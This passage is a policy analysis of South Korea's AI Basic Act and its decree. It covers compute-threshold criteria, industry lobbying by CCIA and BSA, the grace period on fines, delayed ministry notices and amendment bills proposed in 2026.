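A system that reaches 10^26 operations must also meet two other criteria before the duties apply. The draft safety notice required it to use state-of-the-art AI technology and to pose a risk of wide and grave effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Baker Botts described the drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which suggests that a smaller system could also qualify. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 32, and Shin & Kim describe the final rules as requiring all three criteria.

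The extra criteria therefore only narrow the category, so relaxing them could bring more systems under the safety duties. Setting them in a notice was a problem for companies because a minister could relax them without a Cabinet vote. CCIA asked MSIT to move all three criteria into the decree for "clarity and legal certainty", but its proposed amendment only required the ministry's notice to set them out. The decree would have guaranteed that criteria existed while leaving their content to the minister.

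The final decree probably follows CCIA's request rather than the text CCIA drafted. Shin & Kim list the computation, technology and risk criteria together, citing Article 32 of the Act and Article 24 of the decree. If all three are in Article 24, MSIT cannot drop one without revising the decree.

Putting the risk criterion in binding text does not make it easy to apply. Under the draft guideline, companies had to weigh a system's purpose, field of use, foreseeable misuse, similar past cases and the scale of possible harm. BSA found this too vague, especially for a model with no single purpose, and wanted the same factors as in the impact assessments for high-impact AI. By December BSA also wanted a simple procedure for submitting test results and other evidence that a model does not meet the risk criterion. That procedure would suit the criterion well, because deciding whether a risk is "wide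 and grave" takes judgment, unlike calculating a model's computation.

BSA wanted companies to keep their safety documents and submit them only when MSIT investigated actual harm. This request also conflicted with the Act, because Article 32 requires operators to submit the results. A decree or notice can adjust the timetable but cannot limit submission to cases of actual harm.

### The trade argument

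CCIA claimed that the threshold would disproportionately affect US developers while leaving out Korean and Chinese competitors. It warned that this could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under the US-Korea free trade agreement (KORUS). In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the two governments had also promised that US companies would face neither discrimination nor unnecessary barriers in Korea's digital rules. The fact sheet mentioned network fees and platform regulation but not the AI Basic Act, although a US company could plausibly argue that the general promise covers AI.

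In its November press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) said the compute threshold followed overseas practice, citing the US standard of 10^26 operations. That standard came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it was no longer federal policy when MSIT relied on it. Still, a threshold taken from a US standard is difficult to portray as a way to protect Korean companies. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the technical thresholds cover only a very limited set of advanced models. The compute test for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act starts at 10^25, a tenth of Korea's figure.

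The discrimination claim is weak on this evidence. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still disadvantage foreign suppliers, but CCIA named no Korean model that matched the covered US models and escaped the duties. A Korean company would reach the threshold as soon as it trained on the same scale. CCIA also conceded that the requirements were "not onerous" and in line with the industry's voluntary practices. Its technical criticism is stronger, and the capability-based test it prefers might cover the Chinese models that the compute threshold misses.

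CCIA asked Korea to recognise compliance with foreign rules, so that a company already meeting another country's disclosure rules would not have to design a separate notice for Korea. CCIA called this mutual recognition, but its proposed text required nothing of other countries and would only have let the minister accept compliance with foreign rules that protect users to a comparable degree. Shin & Kim's outline of the final decree does not mention such a provision. The September draft already allowed the minister to approve other methods of advance notice, so MSIT may still be able to accept foreign formats without revising the decree.

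### Domestic representatives

Article 36 of the Act requires some operators without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative. Under the final decree, the requirement applies to a company that had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won or AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year. It also applies to a company that averaged more than a million daily Korean users over the last three months of that year, or that has been fined for disobeying a corrective order. The representative submits the results of safety measures, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures for high-impact AI.

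BSA objected that total revenue measures a company's size worldwide rather than its business in Korea. Cooley put 1 trillion won at more than $681 million and expected the test to reach only the largest technology firms. Even so, a company of that size with a few hundred Korean users would need a representative. BSA wanted MSIT to count only revenue from Korean users, which fits the purpose of the rule better, but MSIT kept the total revenue test. Total revenue is easier to check, since companies can book Korean sales in other countries, and a representative costs little for a company of this size.

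BSA also wanted the decree to state that the representative is only a point of contact and is not liable for the operator's conduct. The Act already treats a representative's violation as the operator's own. Stating this limit in the decree would reassure firms that act as representatives, but it would change less than a revenue test tied to Korea.

### Binding rules where they helped

Foreign companies did not consistently prefer either the decree or the guidelines. CCIA wanted the safety criteria in the decree, and BSA wanted its exception for minor edits there. But BSA also asked MSIT to bring the decree back into line with the guideline on C2PA metadata, and it preferred the guideline's division of work between developers and deployers of high-impact AI to the clause in the decree. CCIA was content to leave foreign compliance partly to the minister's judgment.

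Companies' preferences between the decree and the guidelines depended more on what each provision said than on its legal rank. They generally wanted limits on their duties written into binding text, but defended a guideline when it was more workable than the decree. They were not simply seeking the lightest rule, since BSA wanted to delete a clause on deployers even though this would have given some deployers more to do. ITIF extended its complaint about paperwork for high-impact AI to compute thresholds and labelling, and moving the same requirements between the decree and the guidelines would not resolve that complaint.

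## Postponed fines, attempts to delay the duties, and revision in 2026

A company does not break the law merely by departing from an MSIT guideline. The ministry has to show a breach of the Act, as spelled out in the decree or a valid notice. For example, to act against a company that labelled a deepfake only with C2PA metadata, the ministry would have to rely on Article 31(3), not the transparency guideline. The guideline would mainly serve as advance warning of how the ministry interprets the Act.

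### From a complaint to a fine

Article 40 lets MSIT demand documents and investigate when it finds or suspects a breach, and its officials can visit a company's offices to inspect records. According to BSA (2025), the power covers the labelling of generated output and deepfakes, the safety duties for the largest systems, and the duties for high-impact AI. If MSIT confirms a breach, it can order the company to correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43.

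Two failures can lead to a fine without an earlier order: not telling users in advance that a product runs on AI, and not appointing a domestic representative. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, gives both as examples of violations that would go unpunished during the grace period. That period began when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and it changed how MSIT uses its powers without changing the powers themselves.

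| Step | What the law provides | During the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Companies must comply from 22 January 2026 | Unchanged |
| Investigation | MSIT may demand documents and inspect offices | Only in exceptional cases |
| Corrective order | MSIT may order a company to correct a breach | Still available |
| Fine | Up to 30 million won | Deferred for at least a year |

The exception for serious cases applies to investigations. Digital Today reported that MSIT would investigate a violation only if it caused serious social problems, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) described the suspension of fines as covering serious violations too. If a diagnostic system contributed to a patient's death, MSIT could therefore investigate the supplier and issue a corrective order, but it probably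 would not impose a fine unless it changed its policy.

The maximum fine of 30 million won is a minor threat to a large company. It is 0.003 percent of 1 trillion won, the revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a representative. The Stimson Center contrasts it with the EU AI Act's maximum of 35 million euros, but that maximum applies to banned practices, and the Korean Act has no such category. An investigation that exposes confidential material could cost a company far more than 30 million won, so MSIT's restraint over investigations probably relieved large companies more than the postponed fines did.

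BSA wanted the decree to limit investigations. It feared that a complaint alone could lead to an inspection of a data centre or research laboratory, and asked MSIT to act only when it had reasonable grounds to believe that a breach had occurred. It also wanted criteria for identifying improper complaints, a way to appeal, and a court's permission before any on-site inspection. A decree can set the ministry's threshold for acting, but giving the courts a role would probably require amending the Act.

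The November draft already let MSIT decline to investigate when it had enough evidence, or when it judged a complaint improper, for instance because the complainant was pursuing a private interest. The National Human Rights Commission wanted these exceptions deleted. The private-interest exception is more troubling, because a rejected job applicant who complains about a hiring tool nearly always has a private interest in the outcome. If MSIT read it broadly, it could turn away the people the high-impact duties protect.

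### A grace period or a suspension

MSIT could grant the grace period on its own because it decides when to impose fines. A suspension, however, would have changed the date Articles 31 to 36 took effect. The National Assembly had set that date in the Act, so no decree, notice or guideline could change it.

The ministry wrote in documents released with the September draft that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", in Min's translation. BSA disagreed and asked for a suspension of all six articles. It pointed out that the duties would apply to companies from the first day, and that companies would still have to hand over documents, admit inspectors and obey orders. All of this costs money, can expose sensitive information and can damage a company's reputation even without a fine. BSA added that comments on the decree closed on 22 December, which left companies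 less than a month to prepare for rules that were not yet final. CCIA asked for a moratorium of six to twelve months.

BSA also cited the European Commission's proposal to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The EU later amended its AI Act to delay them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). BSA wanted a similar amendment from Korea.

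BSA was right that postponing fines does not legally suspend the duties. The difference mattered less in practice once MSIT said it would rarely investigate. But that promise is only a policy, and a company that relies on it has no protection if the ministry changes it. The duties may also matter in civil claims, since a person harmed by an AI system could cite a breach.

On 24 December, MSIT rejected the calls for a suspension and promised to apply the rules flexibly, according to Yoo. It argued that the grace period was meant to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare, and that if postponing fines achieved this, there was no need to go back to the Assembly. Keeping the duties in force also let the ministry intervene after a death or a serious violation of rights, which a full suspension would have prevented.

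Stimson Center reported that civil society groups objected to a general lack of consequences and accountability in the Act. It gave the example of Grok, a model from the US company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Stimson Center noted that the Act would not protect the people in those pictures and would only require a watermark and allow a fine if it was missing. However, MSIT could fine xAI for a missing watermark only if the company disobeyed an order to add one.

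The objection is strongest for investigations. A fine goes to the state, so postponing it weakens a company's incentive to comply but takes no compensation away from a victim. An investigation can uncover records that a patient or job applicant has no other way to obtain. MSIT reserved investigations for exceptional cases, which left most affected persons without that help for at least a year.

### The Assembly's amendment and the start-up survey

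In 2025 at least one lawmaker proposed delaying implementation by three years, to January 2029, but the Assembly did not adopt the proposal. On 30 December 2025, six days after MSIT had refused a suspension, the Assembly passed an amendment that mostly expanded support for AI. Shin & Kim list changes including priority for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of AI services, venture funding for start-ups and a legal basis for AI research institutes. None of these changes amends Articles 31 to 36. Changes to the National AI Strategy Committee and support for specialists took effect on 22 January 2026, and the measures that needed a decree to set out details took effect on 21 July.

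Small companies had pressed for more time. They complained that the Act applies to every company regardless of size, although few start-ups have legal and compliance staff. In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support organisation, surveyed 101 local AI start-ups. The Stimson Center reported that 98 percent of them did not feel ready to comply.

That is about 99 companies out of 101. If the Startup Alliance had drawn them at random, the share among all Korean AI start-ups would probably lie between 93 and 99.5 percent. But a support organisation's survey may well reach a less typical group, such as companies already worried about the law. A larger problem is that the decree was still a draft in December, so even a diligent company could not have prepared for its final wording. Feeling unready also does not show that a company would have much to do. A start-up with a chatbot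 might need only an advance notice and a label, while one that sells a hiring tool would need the full set of measures for high-impact AI. The survey is good evidence that start-ups wanted more time and clearer instructions, but weak evidence that compliance would be expensive for them.

### Notices that had not appeared

In its 24 December statement on the five most contested subjects, MSIT kept the decree largely as drafted and said it would try to reflect as many of the main comments as possible in later notices and guidelines, according to MLex. It also promised a team of experts to help smaller businesses. Relying on notices and guidelines meant that companies might get clarification sooner, but MSIT could issue these documents, change them or leave them unfinished on its own.

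The notices took longer than the decree. MSIT opened the comment period for the notice on high-impact operators' duties in March 2026 and for the notice on the safety of the largest systems in July. Neither was in force by late October, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). The article reports 19 requests that the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent to the ministry, including one to finish these notices.

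The delay undermines part of the ministry's case for notices, whose main advantage over a decree is speed. The notice on operators' duties was still not final after more than seven months, while the 2026 decree revision took less than two. The delay also left much of the detail on how to perform these duties in drafts and non-binding guidelines, even though companies had owed the duties under the Act and decree since January.

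### What companies asked the support desk

MSIT's support desk consists of experts who helped write the lower-level rules. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online enquiries, according to the Electronic Times in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). About 71 percent of these concerned either the transparency duties (212) or whether a system was high-impact AI (117).

The numbers reflect what companies wanted help with, not how many broke the rules. Transparency probably drew the most questions because labelling applies to anyone who offers a generative service, while far fewer companies sell medical or hiring systems. The desk keeps consultations confidential and accepts anonymous questions. This encourages companies to ask, but private answers do little to help other companies with the same problem.

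Some of the uncertainty lies in the Act itself. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, gave an example at a November seminar, reported in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). A lender builds its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. Because it provides customers with loans, not AI, the lender could argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer and need not tell applicants about the system. Shin & Kim had used almost the same case as an example of a company that is both a developer and a deployer. Kang wanted the rules to exclude the lender's argument, because applicants who do not know that AI assessed them can hardly contest the result.

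The Federation of Korean Industries raised the same problem from the companies' side, asking MSIT to treat AI for internal work differently from services for outside customers, even when affiliated companies share a system. The request excluded high-impact AI, so it is compatible with Kang's position on loans. The federation also wanted to replace the public posting of high-impact measures with a duty on developers to give deployers the relevant information. Civil society groups had also asked for mandatory cooperation from developers, but job applicants would have less information without the public summary.

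Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that the Act or a decree should define "significant effect". Seon argued that the phrase determines whether a company has the high-impact duties, and that companies should be able to predict this from binding text. This is a better argument for a decree than vagueness alone, because clearer examples in a guideline could make the phrase less vague.

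### Changing the rules again

The decree revision of July 2026 did not address these questions. It added detail to the support measures in the December amendment, according to MLex. The draft was layered like the rules on duties, with a trade association confirming which products qualify for priority in procurement and MSIT able to add others by notice. It also counted jobseekers among the "AI-vulnerable" groups, whose views the government must consider when it makes policy. Jobseekers gained a claim to support in using AI. This did not include a right to an explanation from employers that use AI.

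Lawmakers in the Assembly had moved from trying to delay the duties to trying to rewrite them. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Five would change what companies must do or which systems the rules cover.

| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | No label for simple edits such as colour correction |
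| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | Machine-readable marks from developers, marks that users can recognise from deployers |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | Add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management to the high-impact category |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | Operators set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
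| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | The state designates and manages models that pose grave risks to national security or public safety |

Kim Woo-young's bill would add to the Act the exception that BSA had sought in the decree. Jeon's bill would extend the high-impact category to workplace decisions that the Act's example of hiring does not clearly cover. By early August, seven of the nine bills were before the Assembly's science and technology committee. A separate amendment passed in October, as Newspim reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). It requires projects such as those funded by the government to share their AI training data through a public platform, so it belongs with the law's provisions for promoting AI.

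MSIT had meanwhile begun its own review. At the end of March it set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller group, made up of the section leaders and specialists in drafting law, started turning the proposals into legal text, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The public agency running the work was considering two or more versions of a clause where opinions were sharply divided. Civil society thus had a formal place much earlier than in the drafting of the decree. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter, but first had to consult other agencies.

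The National AI Strategy Committee set limits for that reform on 6 November. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that ministries should amend existing laws or lower-level rules before proposing new statutes, and should clarify existing standards for companies rather than add duties. The committee allowed fast legislation where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. These principles favour the clarifications companies want. They make it harder to add a right to an explanation, unless its supporters can show that existing law leaves people in danger.

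At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said the Act does not adequately address compensation or how developers and the companies running their systems should share responsibility. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and wanted lawmakers to work out how the Act should connect with existing liability rules and insurance. But Jeong also wanted an assessment of the social and economic effects before any new regulation.

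MSIT was also revising the guidelines on confirming high-impact AI and on its operators' duties. It aimed to finish in January 2027 and publish them by the middle of the year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026). In late October 2026 the grace period was still "at least one year", so fines could begin as early as 22 January 2027. If the guidelines don't come out until mid-2027 and MSIT does not extend the grace period, companies could face fines for several months before the revised guidelines are published.
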